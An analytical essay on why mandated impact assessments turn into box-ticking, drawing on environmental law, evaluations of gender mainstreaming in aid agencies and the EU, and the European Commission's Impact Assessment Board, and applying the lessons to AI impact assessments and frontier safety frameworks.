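# Why mandated impact assessments become box-ticking, and what would make AI assessments change deployment decisions

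## What an impact assessment is meant to do

An impact assessment is a written analysis of the likely effects of a policy, project or system, which an organisation prepares before deciding whether to go ahead. Governments use them for roads and dams, new laws, databases of personal information and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The field's professional body, the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), defines an impact as the difference between what would happen with the action and what would happen without it, so an assessment is a forecast. *Equality Governance via Policy Analysis?*, a study of gender assessment in Canada and the European Union, notes that a review of a policy that has already run is usually called an evaluation.

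### From environmental law to AI

The idea entered US federal law with the National Environmental Policy Act, enacted on 1 January 1970. ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the US agency that studies administrative procedure, describes it as the first federal statute to use the "impact statement" approach. At a Senate hearing in April 1969, witnesses, chiefly the political scientist Lynton Caldwell, had urged Congress to add an "action-forcing" mechanism to make agencies act on the environmental policy it was about to declare. The Act therefore required agencies to attach a detailed statement to every major federal proposal with significant environmental effects. The responsible official had to cover the expected effects, the harms that would be unavoidable if the project went ahead, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and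 any irreversible commitment of resources. Other affected agencies had to be able to comment, and the public had to be able to read the statement.

The Act requires an agency to analyse a project's environmental effects, but in 1980 the Supreme Court held that it does not oblige the agency to favour the environment in its decision. A court can halt a project because the impact statement is missing or inadequate, and ACUS reports that agencies still frequently lose such cases. Once the agency completes the procedure, however, it may build the project as originally planned. Observers credit the statements with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values, though they have by no means ended environmental damage.

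A quarter of a century later, governments applied the same device to equality between women and men. In September 1995, delegates from 192 countries at the United Nations' Fourth World Conference on Women in Beijing adopted a commitment to analyse the effects of policies on women and on men before taking decisions. This officially endorsed gender mainstreaming, the commitment to consider gender equality in every policy area and at every stage. The officials who normally make the policy are supposed to do this, but *Mainstreaming Gender in Global Governance* (Hafner-Burton and Pollack, 2002) points out that some of them may have little experience of gender issues or interest in them.

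A number of European governments adopted gender impact assessments after the 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing, according to a European Commission guide. The central question, according to the EU's gender equality institute (EIGE), is whether a law, policy or programme reduces, maintains or increases inequalities between women and men. The Dutch version, which dates from the early 1990s, consisted of eight questions for officials to ask about a proposal before carrying it out. In November 1996 the responsible minister sent parliament a letter, *Emancipatiebeleid 1997* (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid), listing the subjects planned for assessment in the short term. One was a funding model for vocational education that would start in 2000, so the assessment could still change it. Another was part of a Working Hours Act that would be fully in force within five weeks, which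 was too soon for the assessment to shape it, and the minister wanted the assessment mainly as preparation for a later evaluation. Verloo (1999) observed in *Gender Mainstreaming* that no systematic procedure guaranteed that Dutch ministries would use the tool at all.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) describe algorithmic impact assessments as an emerging form of accountability modeled on these older assessments in other domains. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), an early and detailed proposal, called for public agencies to assess automated decision systems before committing to use them. An agency would disclose each system, examine it for errors, bias and harm, take public comments, and plan how outside researchers could study it once it was running. The duty would apply however an agency acquired a system. They had in mind the New Orleans police,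 who had received Palantir's analytics platform under a 2012 agreement. Because the platform was free, it was less visible to the city council. The mayor's office declined to renew the agreement only after journalists exposed it in 2018.

Software also changes after launch in a way that a dam does not. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) takes the environmental statement as its model and argues that documents about an AI system must change as the system does.

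### Three kinds of AI assessment

The phrase "AI impact assessment" now covers three arrangements, which differ mainly in who can insist on a different decision.

The law requires companies to carry out some assessments. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) analyses Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which introduces a fundamental rights impact assessment for deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, including public authorities. The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review (July 2026), in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. European data protection law already imposes a similar duty. An organisation that finds a high risk in its handling of personal data must consult the data protection authority, though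 it need not publish the assessment.

The difficulty with this kind of assessment is that the company assesses itself. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst says such assessments should make builders think about harm early, while the system is still easy to change, and leave a record from which regulators can learn. Only the firm has the knowledge to do either, but it also wants to make a profit and avoid liability. Selbst expects those pressures to frustrate the first aim in the short term and to affect the second less. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes going beyond disclosure with a "human impact statement", modeled partly on California's environmental legislation, that includes a substantive commitment to accountability and non-discrimination as well as a procedure.

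Governments also require their own agencies to complete assessments. Canada uses a questionnaire for automated decision systems, and Reisman and colleagues proposed assessments for public agencies in 2018. A government can in principle order its own agency to stop using a system, which is more direct than suing a company. But private firms develop almost all AI systems, including those the public sector uses, so the official who completes the form may know little about how the system works.

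The last kind of assessment is one that an AI company imposes on itself. The leading developers publish rules, called frontier safety frameworks, on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They report the tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The company writes the rules, runs most of the tests and decides whether to deploy the model.

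### When an assessment is a ritual

Box-ticking is better defined as an assessment for which no possible result would change the decision, whether by cancelling the project, redesigning it, delaying it or adding conditions. People usually use the term for carelessly completed forms, but a hasty two-page form can stop a bad project and a thorough report can go unread. This definition applies the field's own definition of an impact to the assessment itself, by comparing what the organisation does after the assessment with what it would have done without it.

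Suppose launching an AI system gains 10 if the system is safe and loses 100 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 5%. Without further information, launching is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so it makes sense to launch. Now suppose there is a test that flags 80% of harmful systems and 10% of safe ones.

| System and test result | Probability | Contribution if the launch always goes ahead | Contribution if a flag cancels the launch |
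|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no flag | 85.5% | 8.55 | 8.55 |
| Safe, flag | 9.5% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Harmful, flag | 4% | −4 | 0 |
| Harmful, no flag | 1% | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 100% | 4.5 | 7.55 |

Obeying the test raises the value of the decision from 4.5 to 7.55. The whole gain comes from the two rows with a flag, where cancelling gives up 0.95 and avoids a loss of 4. If the launch goes ahead whatever the test result, the value stays at 4.5, however good the report is. Managers who override half the flags at random lose half the gain.

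Rituals are hard to spot from outside because the definition depends on how the organisation would have responded to results it may never have received. In the example, the test raises a flag only 13.5% of the time, so an organisation that always obeys it would still have about a 23% chance of making ten launches in a row without a cancellation (treating the launches as independent). Thirty in a row would be suspicious, since the chance is only about 1%. When the record is short, an observer has to ask what the organisation would have done if the test had raised a flag, and look for a rule written down beforehand or a past refusal.

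A test can become a ritual even when everyone involved is honest. In the example, a flag raises the chance of harm from 5% to about 30%, which is enough reason to cancel when harm costs 100. But suppose the company bears only 20 of that 100 and the public bears the rest. The flagged launches then bring the company 0.95 and cost it 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, so it does slightly better by launching anyway. The break-even point is a share of just under 24. A company that bears less than that and considers only its own interest will ignore this test every time, even though the test may be excellent.

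A weak test can also leave the decision unchanged, even when an organisation counts the full loss. If the test flagged 15% of harmful systems and 10% of safe ones, a flag would raise the estimated chance of harm to only about 7%, and launching remains worthwhile up to about 9%. So for an assessment to change a decision, it must be accurate enough to justify a different one, and the decision-maker must have a reason to act on it.

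The calculation leaves out Selbst's second aim. A report that changed nothing at the time may still help a court or a later regulator. That benefit is separate from a better launch decision, and an organisation should not get credit for one by pointing to the other.

### Three measures of success

A claim that an assessment "works" can mean that the organisation carried it out as the rules require, that it changed what the organisation decided, or that people suffered less harm as a result.

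Canada's federal government has made clear progress in requiring gender analysis, which departments have had to include in every memorandum to cabinet since 2016. But the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up on Gender-Based Analysis Plus* (2022) found that the secretariat reviewing spending proposals could still approve one whose gender analysis lacked robust methods or data. Monitoring was also weak enough that the auditors thought it difficult to tell whether the government's actions were improving equality.

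The second and third measures, changed decisions and reduced harm, can also differ. In the worked example, seven in ten cancelled systems were in fact safe, so a count of blocked launches would badly overstate the harm prevented, although the test is still well worth having. The count can also miss harm that was prevented. Engineers who know that a test is coming may fix a fault before anyone runs it, and then the assessment has reduced harm even though the file shows a clean result and an unchanged decision. Evaluators understandably report mostly on procedure, because it leaves documents they can count, but the completion rate can be high even if no assessment changes a decision or reduces harm.

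### How far the comparison with gender assessments reaches

In both gender and AI assessments, staff have to examine a concern that is not their main goal, inside an organisation that mostly wants the project to proceed. Their main responsibility is the pension reform they are drafting or the model they are building. Experience with gender mainstreaming is therefore useful for judging whether organisations act on the problems an assessment flags, but of little use for judging how accurate a test of an AI model is.

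AI assessments have an advantage in accuracy over policy assessments because a company can run a model on thousands of tasks before release and watch what it does, while a ministry cannot try out a pension law on the population and then withdraw it without harm. This advantage is limited because the tests only measure what the model does under test conditions. The model's impact also depends on who uses it, for what, and with which safeguards. Those questions are closer to policy analysis and are just as uncertain.

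However, an AI company that holds back a model may lose customers to a competitor, while a government that holds back the pension reform faces no such risk. If the competitor then releases something equally dangerous, holding back may also prevent less harm than the example assumes. Generalizing from findings about ministries could therefore lead us to overestimate how easy AI assessments are to enforce, at least where companies decide for themselves whether to release a model.

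AI assessments also have to be done faster, because new models are released every few weeks, while a major law may take years. The shorter time encourages companies to copy the last assessment. But frequent releases also give a company many more chances to compare its predictions with what happened, if it keeps the predictions and assigns someone to check them.

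## What evaluations of gender mainstreaming found

Most of the evidence on whether gender analysis changes decisions comes from development agencies. They adopted gender mainstreaming soon after the Beijing conference, and many have evaluation offices that report on how the agency's own policies work. Their staff assess irrigation schemes, schools and loans to foreign governments, but the task is much the same as assessing domestic laws.

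The African Development Bank commissioned a broad survey of this evidence, which Risby and Todd published as *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (2011). They collected about 100 evaluations from 1990 to 2010 and kept the 26 that dealt specifically with gender across a whole theme or organisation. They left out academic studies, evaluations of single projects, and reviews in which managers assessed their own work. They coded each report for four conditions that they thought mainstreaming needed: leadership, money and staff, usable procedures, and incentives with accountability. They did not formally grade the evaluations for quality, so their counts show how common a finding was more than how well it was established. None of the 26 covers the African Development Bank itself, which had never commissioned a gender evaluation.

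### Analysis that stops at the design stage

In 22 of the 26 reports, evaluators thought staff used gender analysis too little to build gender concerns into projects effectively. When staff did use gender analysis or checklists, they usually did so while designing a project and did not return to them once work began. Risby and Todd conclude that staff often included gender in a design to meet approval requirements, then dropped it during implementation, when they concentrated on the project's main goals.

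Sometimes the analysis was close to a ritual, with no visible effect even on the design. In 2001 and 2002, Norway's aid agency made gender a standard part of its studies of private-sector development. Gender generally appeared in the description of the problem but not among the activities proposed in the same document.

Canada's aid agency had a policy calling for systematic gender analysis, yet Risby and Todd report that 23% of its projects had none. The true share may have been higher. For *Evaluation of CIDA's Implementation of Its Policy on Gender Equality*, Rostum, Johnson and colleagues (2008) examined 200 project files, half of them for projects the agency had designated as gender equality work. Such projects received under 5% of Canadian aid by the agency's own coding, which the evaluators thought an underestimate. If the 23% comes from those files without reweighting, the share with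 no gender analysis was probably higher among ordinary projects.

Bad guidance explains little of this. Most evaluators thought the handbooks and toolkits were good but seldom used by staff. The UK aid department's evaluators called its 2002 gender manual "an excellent resource document", but the staff they interviewed were unfamiliar with it.

Evaluators call the wider problem "policy evaporation", in which a firm commitment at headquarters gradually disappears on its way to the field. A commitment can also disappear over time. Norway's aid agency followed its 1997 gender strategy with an action plan, but evaluators later could not find the plan in the agency's archive and had to learn about it from a former gender adviser. They concluded that it had "died a quiet death". In 16 of the 26 reports, evaluators blamed competing priorities. As one evaluation put it, "When you have 50 priorities,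 you have none." These priorities included poverty reduction, corruption and climate change, and each tended to come with its own guidelines and toolkit.

Criticism from evaluators did little to stop policy evaporation. The World Bank's evaluators reported almost the same failures of leadership and accountability in 1995, 2005 and 2010. Madsen (2016), in *Gender mainstreaming in the Danish international development agency (Danida)*, found that the same obstacles recur in evaluations going back to the agency's first policy paper on women in 1987. The agency usually responded with a new strategy and more tools. Madsen interviewed only six employees, but the repetition is visible in the published evaluations.

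### The Dutch screening test

The Dutch aid programme tried to solve the problem by making the assessment compulsory. It had introduced checklists in the early 1980s, but staff used them inconsistently and the ministry discarded them in 1992. It replaced them with a "development screening test", which checked whether a proposed project followed national policies, including the policy on women.

The foreign ministry's evaluation inspectorate, IOB, examined the results in *Vrouwen en Ontwikkeling* ("Women and Development", 1998). The report covers Dutch aid from 1985 to 1996 and draws on fieldwork in Burkina Faso and Kenya, with further data from Bangladesh, Bolivia and Egypt. Most staff saw the test mainly as a step required to get a proposal approved, or "an administrative ritual", in the words Risby and Todd quote.

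This happened even though projects needed the test to win approval. IOB found that the test was not always easy to use, that managers did little to encourage its use, and that the ministry did not hold staff firmly enough to the requirements. So staff had to complete the test, but what they wrote in it mattered much less. A compulsory test guarantees paperwork, but it can change a project only if someone is willing to send a poor assessment back.

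Timing was another weakness. Most of the Dutch tools applied to the preparation of a project, and IOB pointed out that attention to women could disappear again at each of the many steps after approval. One of these steps was choosing the organisation that would carry out the work. If the ministry had not checked then whether the organisation was capable of involving women, getting them involved later was very hard.

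Yet more women took part in Dutch aid projects in 1996 than in 1985 in Kenya, Burkina Faso, and parts of the programmes in Bangladesh and Bolivia. The main benefit to them was a better economic position. IOB credited the women's specialists the ministry had posted to its embassies with strongly advancing the policy, and it judged a separate fund for women's organisations effective and efficient. It thought the tests and checklists had little practical value beyond reminding staff of the subject. Those reminders may have made the specialists' work easier, but nobody measured this. An agency can evidently make progress on equality while staff treat its assessment form as a formality, so the progress is not evidence that the form worked.

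Dutch policy makers similarly found the eight-question assessments of domestic policies "uncomfortable, costly and of little use" and neglected them for that reason, according to a 2006 study by Roggeband and Verloo that Madsen cites.

### What detailed legal duties changed in the EU

The EU's treaties oblige it to promote equality between women and men in all its activities, which might lead its officials to take the analysis more seriously. The European Court of Auditors' *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021) tested whether they did from 2014 to early 2021. The auditors chose five funding programmes that made up 66% of the EU's seven-year budget. They read the eight impact assessments for the programmes' legislation, reviewed 12 national and regional programmes in Spain and Romania, and hired an expert to study farm payments in four countries.

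Of the eight impact assessments, only the one for the new social fund contained even a limited gender analysis. The one for farm policy briefly described the situation of women in rural areas. The European Commission's newer guidelines recommended that officials consider gender equality, but only when "proportionate". None of the other assessments explained why a gender analysis would have been disproportionate.

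The Commission's own quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, had seen the same problem in a larger sample. Of the 129 impact assessments it scrutinised in 2017 and 2018, only 6 mentioned gender equality. Gender may have hardly mattered to the subjects of some of the other 123, but if officials can omit the analysis without giving a reason, readers can't tell whether they judged it irrelevant or never thought about it. The auditors therefore recommended that the Commission either carry out the analysis or explain why it had not.

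More encouragingly, the auditors found that detailed legal requirements made a difference. The five programmes operated under different rules, which allows a rough comparison.

| Programme, 2014–2020 | What the law required on gender | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Social, regional and rural development funds | Promote equality during preparation, implementation, monitoring and evaluation, using tools such as advance evaluations and selection criteria | All 12 programmes contained a gender analysis, but their reports lacked information on results |
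| Erasmus+ (study and training abroad) | Collect data by sex for 2 of 25 key indicators | A table of expected effects on equality, without a proper analysis |
| Direct payments to farmers | Nothing | No analysis, and no EU data on how much went to women and to men |

In Spain and Romania, the law also led authorities to use gender criteria that could change which projects received funding. For one urban development programme, the Spanish authorities asked an expert body to score how well each proposal took account of gender, and used the score in selecting proposals. Romania gave extra points to applicants for social funding whose projects included measures against sex discrimination. The auditors do not report how many applicants won or lost funding as a result, so we don't know how much the criteria affected the selection.

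This comparison is only suggestive. The auditors did not choose Spain and Romania at random, since one of their criteria was whether a country had tested the EU gender institute's budgeting tools. Even where the law was detailed, officials followed it more often when preparing a programme than when running or monitoring it, the same pattern Risby and Todd had found in aid agencies. Still, the detailed rules covered regional and rural development as well as social spending, so the difference is not simply that officials did the analysis where gender seemed obviously relevant.

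Better analysis would not have changed the farm payments in Sweden, because officials there lacked the authority to act on it. Sweden applies gender analysis to its national budget and had the relevant figures. In 2019, women made up 16% of Swedish applicants for farm support but received 7% of the money. Payments depend on land area, so the gap may have several causes. But the Swedish authorities told the auditors' expert that they could not use gender budgeting to correct it, because they were only implementing an EU policy and the EU's rules did not make gender budgeting mandatory.

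A legal duty can also easily be dropped. The Commission's first proposal for common rules for the 2021–2027 funds left out the equality provisions that had applied to the previous period, and only a later version included similar ones.

### More coverage, less depth

The newest evaluations describe a different problem from the one in Risby and Todd's survey. The evaluation offices of the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the European Investment Bank, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency, reported on gender in 2024 and early 2025. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, compared their findings in a summary of an event it held in November 2025.

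Staff at these banks now rarely leave gender out. In 2012, 49% of the Asian Development Bank's operations and 44% of the World Bank's included some gender elements in their design. By 2023, the figures were 99% and 93%. IFAD, which counted only projects with explicit gender equality objectives, reached 44%.

All four banks give each project a score or "tag" at the design stage for how well it incorporates gender. The evaluators found that this encouraged staff to meet the minimum standard on every project instead of doing ambitious work on the projects where gender mattered most. At the World Bank, low-scoring projects grew as a share of the total. Such a project might count its female beneficiaries and consult some women without addressing inequality. Staff at the Asian Development Bank added meaningless gender indicators to get loans approved. At IFAD, the time and money spent on project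 design fell as compliance with gender mainstreaming rose.

The African Development Bank, which published the 2011 survey, later had a similar experience. It reported that a project could count as having mainstreamed gender even if its actions were nominal and led to no discernible change (African Development Bank, 2020). Figures on mainstreaming can depend heavily on how success is defined. When World Bank evaluators looked at 307 policy loans in 2010, they counted a loan as including gender if it contained at least one relevant measure. Even by that standard, only 53 qualified, and gender measures made up less than 1% of all the measures in the loans.

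The older complaint was largely that staff skipped the analysis, and the newer one is that they do a little of it everywhere. We should be careful about inferring a trend, because the older evaluators judged the quality and use of analysis, while the tags record what a project document contains. But the banks have clearly become much better at following the procedure, and there is much less evidence of changed decisions or better outcomes. Box-ticking may even have become harder for outsiders to spot, because a weak analysis can earn a passing score, while a missing one is visible in the file.

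The *Review of Corporate Gender Equality Evaluations in the United Nations System* (2015), led by UN Women, the UN's gender equality agency, analysed 17 evaluations completed between 2006 and 2014. Most of these predate a UN-wide action plan with 15 performance indicators. UN organisations later reported considerable progress under the plan, but the reviewers cautioned that no external, independent evaluation had yet confirmed it. The development banks' experience suggests seeking such confirmation before treating a higher self-reported score as a change in what an organisation does.

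### Where mainstreaming went better

Risby and Todd name one agency that seemed to be breaking the pattern. Australia's aid programme, then known as AusAID, introduced its first gender action plan in 2001, and staff used it unevenly. A second plan, in 2008, required monitoring and annual reviews of the gender plans within aid programmes. AusAID also made senior and middle managers directly responsible for implementation and results, introduced a quality-reporting tool, and increased its gender specialists from one to six, at least one of them at director level.

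This is the survey's best example of an agency connecting its gender analysis to accountability. It is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The Australian report that Risby and Todd cite for the new system dates from 2008, the same year as the plan, so it could describe the routine but probably not its long-term effects. AusAID expected to keep relying on monitoring "inputs and processes" in the short term when claiming credit for results. It also changed several things at once, so we cannot tell whether the annual reviews mattered more than, for example, having six specialists instead of one.

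The Asian Development Bank had some success with gender specialists it hired locally in six countries. They helped both the bank's staff and the governments it worked with, though their positions relied on temporary funding. This resembles the Dutch experience with embassy specialists and suggests that a knowledgeable person working close to the project can do more than a form sent from headquarters. Staff who had a gender role on top of another job generally had much less influence.

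Gender analysis also lasted longer in education and health than in other sectors. Staff there understood how equality would improve their results, and they had data. In a school programme, for example, enrolling girls is already part of the purpose, and staff can count how many enrol. Road engineers were harder to persuade. Some of the district engineers in a Swedish-funded programme in Kenya found the gender training "a real eye-opener", but the trainers thought it unrealistic to expect the engineers to champion the issue, because under their performance contracts they were assessed on the quality of the roads.

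### What the evaluations cannot show

Very few of these evaluators measured whether women and men became more equal. Risby and Todd had meant to document results, but they scaled this back because most agencies had no system for recording them. The evaluators therefore studied procedures and organisations instead. The Evaluation Cooperation Group's *Gender Equality and Development Evaluation Units* (2012), a review of 11 gender evaluations for the development banks' evaluators, found that many agencies had never even defined what they meant by gender equality, so almost any activity involving women could count as a success. The review quotes a 2006 British evaluation that compares assessing progress in mainstreaming to "picking up mercury".

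The outcomes that evaluators did report were better than the record on procedure would suggest. The Evaluation Cooperation Group found important contributions in education and women's economic opportunities, and much weaker ones in reproductive health and the sharing of household work. The World Bank's *Gender and Development*, which evaluated the bank's support from 2002 to 2008, examined 12 countries in detail. It concluded that the bank had probably contributed substantially to gender equality in four, modestly in six and weakly in two. Across the 12 countries, 42% of the relevant projects produced substantial outcomes.

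The same evaluation found that the World Bank had never put its planned accountability system for gender into practice. Some projects clearly helped women anyway, but more might have succeeded with the system. Testing this would require comparing similar projects with and without a serious gender analysis, or with and without consequences for ignoring it. None of the evaluations described here made such a comparison.

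The number of reviews can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the reviews agree partly as a result of drawing on the same material. One of the Evaluation Cooperation Group's 11 evaluations is Risby and Todd's survey, and most of the other ten cover agencies and years that the survey already included. EBRD's *Connecting the Dots* (2025), which updates an earlier review of 12 evaluations from eight international financial institutions, overlaps with the four banks in the Center for Global Development's summary.

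Some of the explanations are close to circular. Evaluators in all 26 of Risby and Todd's reports thought leadership was important, but none explicitly defined it, and one sign they used was how much money and staff managers had provided. Most also concluded that funding was too low, although few had good budget data. They inferred this partly from staff not using the tools and the lack of visible results. If we infer low funding from poor results, we cannot then use it to explain them.

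The same caution applies to the most popular remedy, holding managers to account for gender results. Evaluators stressed incentives in 20 of the 26 reports, and many recommended this kind of accountability. But Risby and Todd warn that the discussion of what such systems would achieve is "almost entirely hypothetical", because hardly any agency had a coherent one to evaluate. Where agencies did try parts of the remedy, box-ticking could still occur. The World Food Programme had included gender among the competencies it expected in individual performance reports. Its evaluators found that staff had scattered stock phrases from the gender policy through these reports, which made it impossible to tell who could actually do the work.

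## The view that nobody is rewarded or penalised for the result

Evaluators who want managers held to account for gender results assume that officials ignore the analysis because they face no penalty for ignoring it. Hafner-Burton and Pollack (2008), in *Mainstreaming Gender in the European Union*, turned this assumption into a theory and tested it inside the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes new laws.

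### Why an official would ignore an added concern

Hafner-Burton and Pollack treat gender mainstreaming as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal wants an agent to do something the agent has little reason to do. Here the principals are the commissioners at the top of the organisation, and the agents are thousands of officials in departments with their own goals and expertise. An official drafting an energy law may think that gender is irrelevant to it, or that the analysis will slow the law down. If the theory is right, such officials will consistently act on gender only if doing so is in their own interest.

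In this theory, an incentive is "hard" if the duty is binding and precise about who must do what, and if someone monitors compliance and rewards or penalises it. Making promotion depend on the results would be a very hard incentive. Publicly ranking departments is milder but still hard, because an official may work to avoid embarrassment without caring any more about equality. Training, handbooks and networks are soft because they rely on persuasion. Gender impact assessments fall in between. They involve more obligation than a handbook does, but an official can complete one without anybody judging it.

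Hafner-Burton and Pollack accept that persuasion sometimes works, mainly where the new concern fits what a department already wants. So the theory predicts that soft incentives will produce a few enthusiastic departments and very little activity elsewhere.

### Gender mainstreaming in the Commission

The Commission committed itself to gender mainstreaming in 1996 and relied almost entirely on soft incentives. The group of commissioners in charge was supposed to meet every quarter but met only once in 2007. A network of officials met more often but attracted mostly junior staff, "the poor sods who have to go back and nag at the hierarchy", as one official put it. Most training was voluntary. In 1998 the Commission compiled a report on each department's progress, which it planned to repeat every year but never did.

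An official in the employment department, which led the policy, told the researchers that colleagues had no strong incentive to consider gender. National health ministers, for example, were unlikely to send back a proposal because it neglected gender. Leaving it out would therefore attract little notice and probably not harm anyone's career.

Hafner-Burton and Pollack counted the activities in the Commission's work programme on gender equality. Of 41 departments and services, 17 listed no activity in 2007, and another 15 listed one or two. The employment department listed 40 of the 91 activities.

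These figures somewhat overstate the neglect, because many of the 17 were internal services, such as translation, that make little policy. Among the 23 departments responsible for policy or external relations, only six listed nothing. But those six included competition, taxation, and energy and transport. They also included the environment department, which was trying to persuade the others to take up its concern.

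The total had risen from 59 activities in 2006, so there was some progress under soft incentives. But nearly half of the increase came from the employment department, and most of the other active departments had started within a few years of 1996. The count shows reasonably well where the activity was, but it is a poor measure of how much the activity achieved because an internal memo can count as much as a new law.

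### Targets and rankings for recruitment

The Commission's second gender policy was to recruit and promote more women within its own staff. It had run three programmes since 1988, all relying on encouragement, and had added non-binding targets in 1995. Between 1994 and 2004, women's share rose from 14% to 23.5% among its administrative officials and from 2% to 13.2% among its directors.

An outside evaluation found that departments had carried out the third programme very inconsistently. In 2004 Neil Kinnock, the commissioner in charge of administrative reform, introduced a stricter programme with yearly targets for appointing women. Each department had to make a senior official responsible, write this into the official's job description, and report on progress every year. The personnel department published the results, and its first report named 20 departments and services that had failed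 to adopt an action plan. One official said it was "horrible" for a commissioner's chief aide to have to explain that their department was among the worst.

Targets and public criticism were not enough at first. The Commission missed its targets for 2004, and in the first half of 2006 it was behind in all three job categories. It then introduced binding measures from April 2007. Departments that fell short had to explain themselves in writing, selection panels had to include enough women, and all managers had to take training. In 2007 the Commission met its targets in all three categories for the first time. Women received 35.1% of appointments in senior management, 31.5% in middle management and 54.2% in other administrative posts.

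The binding measures can't explain all of the improvement. They were mainly a response to slow progress in middle management, and women had already received 35.7% of senior appointments in 2006. The Commission's first evidence that the measures worked came from only 14 selection procedures, and women got the job in seven of them. If women's chance of getting each job had stayed at 30%, they would still have got seven or more of the 14 about 9% of the time. Much of the improvement also came from hiring nationals of countries that had recently joined the EU, while women from the older member states continued to lag. A larger pool of female candidates might have raised the figures without any change in incentives.

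Even so, the comparison supports the theory. Researchers generally expect recruitment targets to meet more resistance than gender mainstreaming, because targets threaten the careers of the men already in an organisation. Yet the Commission's recruitment programme, although its main sanction was embarrassment, made faster and more consistent progress than mainstreaming did.

However, recruitment is much easier to measure than the quality of an analysis. A department can report what share of its new managers are women, and raising that share is the policy's aim. No comparable figure measures how well a transport policy takes account of women's needs. Several officials made this point to the researchers, who accept it but argue that naming responsible officials, requiring reports and publicly criticising poor performers could still work for gender mainstreaming. The recruitment programme does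 not show that these measures would work there.

### A board that sent drafts back

The Commission's environmental policy is a closer parallel to impact assessment. From 1993, departments had to put a "green star" on proposals with significant environmental effects and then assess those effects. Each department decided which of its proposals qualified. *Mainstreaming international governance* (Pollack and Hafner-Burton, 2010) reports that several years later a researcher could find no reference to such an assessment in any Commission document. The EU's treaty at the time required its other policies to take account of environmental protection, so the duty was legally binding, but nobody within the Commission enforced it.

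In 2002 the Commission announced a broader system that required departments to assess the economic, social and environmental effects of every major proposal. At first no central body checked the quality of the work. Early assessments rarely quantified the effects and often did not consider the costs and benefits of alternatives.

The Commission's president created the Impact Assessment Board in November 2006. Its five members were senior officials from different departments, but they served in a personal capacity and answered only to the president. The board examined every draft and could ask the department to revise and resubmit it. It did so for 9% of drafts in 2007, 33% in 2008 and 37% in 2009, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Board Report for 2009* (2010).

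The board could not block a proposal, but its opinion went to the commissioners with the proposal, and the Commission later published the opinion. Staff interviewed for the European Court of Auditors' *Impact assessments in the EU institutions* (2010) said this put pressure on departments to produce good drafts.

The board sometimes changed the policy as well as the assessment. Its secretariat reviewed the final assessments for 50 adopted proposals and found substantial changes in 41% of them. The transport department had wanted to create a European coordinator for investigating air accidents, but after discussions with the board it decided that a network of investigation authorities would achieve the same aims more efficiently. It also dropped a compulsory element of a plan for financing airport security because it could not justify acting at EU level. The board's own staff did the counting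 and chose these examples.

It is harder to say whether the assessments improved overall. Pollack and Hafner-Burton take the rising share of returned drafts as a sign that the board was growing bolder. According to the European Commission report, the rise from 33% to 37% shows that quality "remains a challenge", although the board had begun applying new guidelines in 2009. A reviewer may return more drafts because the drafts are worse or because its standards are higher, so the rate alone is weak evidence about quality. The board did report a general improvement. Pollack and Hafner-Burton also cite a study by Cecot and colleagues that found gradual improvement after 2005, but it was published in 2008, so it can have covered little of the board's work.

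Departments could still sidestep the board. They had to consult each other before adopting a proposal, and the file should have included the board's opinion. In 2009, they added the opinion late in 27% of cases and left it out in 13%. They also submitted 60% of their drafts to the board after the deadline.

### Enforcement for some effects and not others

Assessments under the tougher system gave little coverage to environmental effects, although these were one of the system's three official subjects. Franz and Kirkpatrick (2007), cited by Pollack and Hafner-Burton, examined 13 assessments that the Commission carried out after tightening its guidelines in 2005. Economic effects received high coverage in 10 of them. Only five considered environmental effects, and only three did so in any detail.

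Because of its date, this study mainly tests the new guidelines and provides little evidence about the board. But the European Court of Auditors found a similar imbalance in a sample covering 2003 to 2008. Departments assessed environmental effects less often than economic ones, and were less likely to put figures on them. The auditors offered the innocent explanation that not every kind of effect matters for every proposal. In their survey of national delegates who had used the assessments, 58% thought the balance was appropriate and 25% disagreed.

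Pollack and Hafner-Burton offer a less innocent explanation. The revised guidelines were more specific about economic effects but did comparatively little to clarify the environmental rules. The president, who appointed the board, prioritised economic growth and less red tape. In 2009 the board commented on the analysis of economic effects in more than 60% of cases and on the analysis of environmental effects in about 25%.

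This does not prove that the board was indifferent to the environment. One of its five members came from the environment department, and the board complained that departments paid too little attention to indirect environmental effects. Economic effects also appear in every assessment, so reviewers have more to comment on.

Gender is a clearer example. A decade after the board began its work, departments were used to a central reviewer who could send back their drafts, but the guidelines still did not require a gender analysis, and hardly any assessments mentioned gender equality. Hard incentives seem to improve only the parts of an assessment that the enforcers care about.

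This raises the question of why leaders would set up hard incentives for a concern at all. Pollack and Hafner-Burton conclude that the most powerful people in the EU had chosen weak arrangements for gender and the environment, despite evaluations that pointed to stronger ones. In the recruitment programme, Kinnock and his successor, Siim Kallas, wrote strict rules and enforced them vigorously. We cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of two commissioners who wanted them to work. An organisation with less interested leaders might copy the rules and achieve much less.

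All of these cases also come from the Commission, and the researchers call for tests in other organisations.

### Would penalties only improve the paperwork?

Many officials believe hard incentives would backfire. The political scientist Catherine Weaver found that gender advocates at the World Bank deliberately avoided formal mandates because they expected mandates to cause resentment and "a sterile filling-in of boxes". They thought patient persuasion would lead colleagues to take the subject seriously of their own accord. Many Commission officials also preferred training and awareness-raising, though they admitted these take time.

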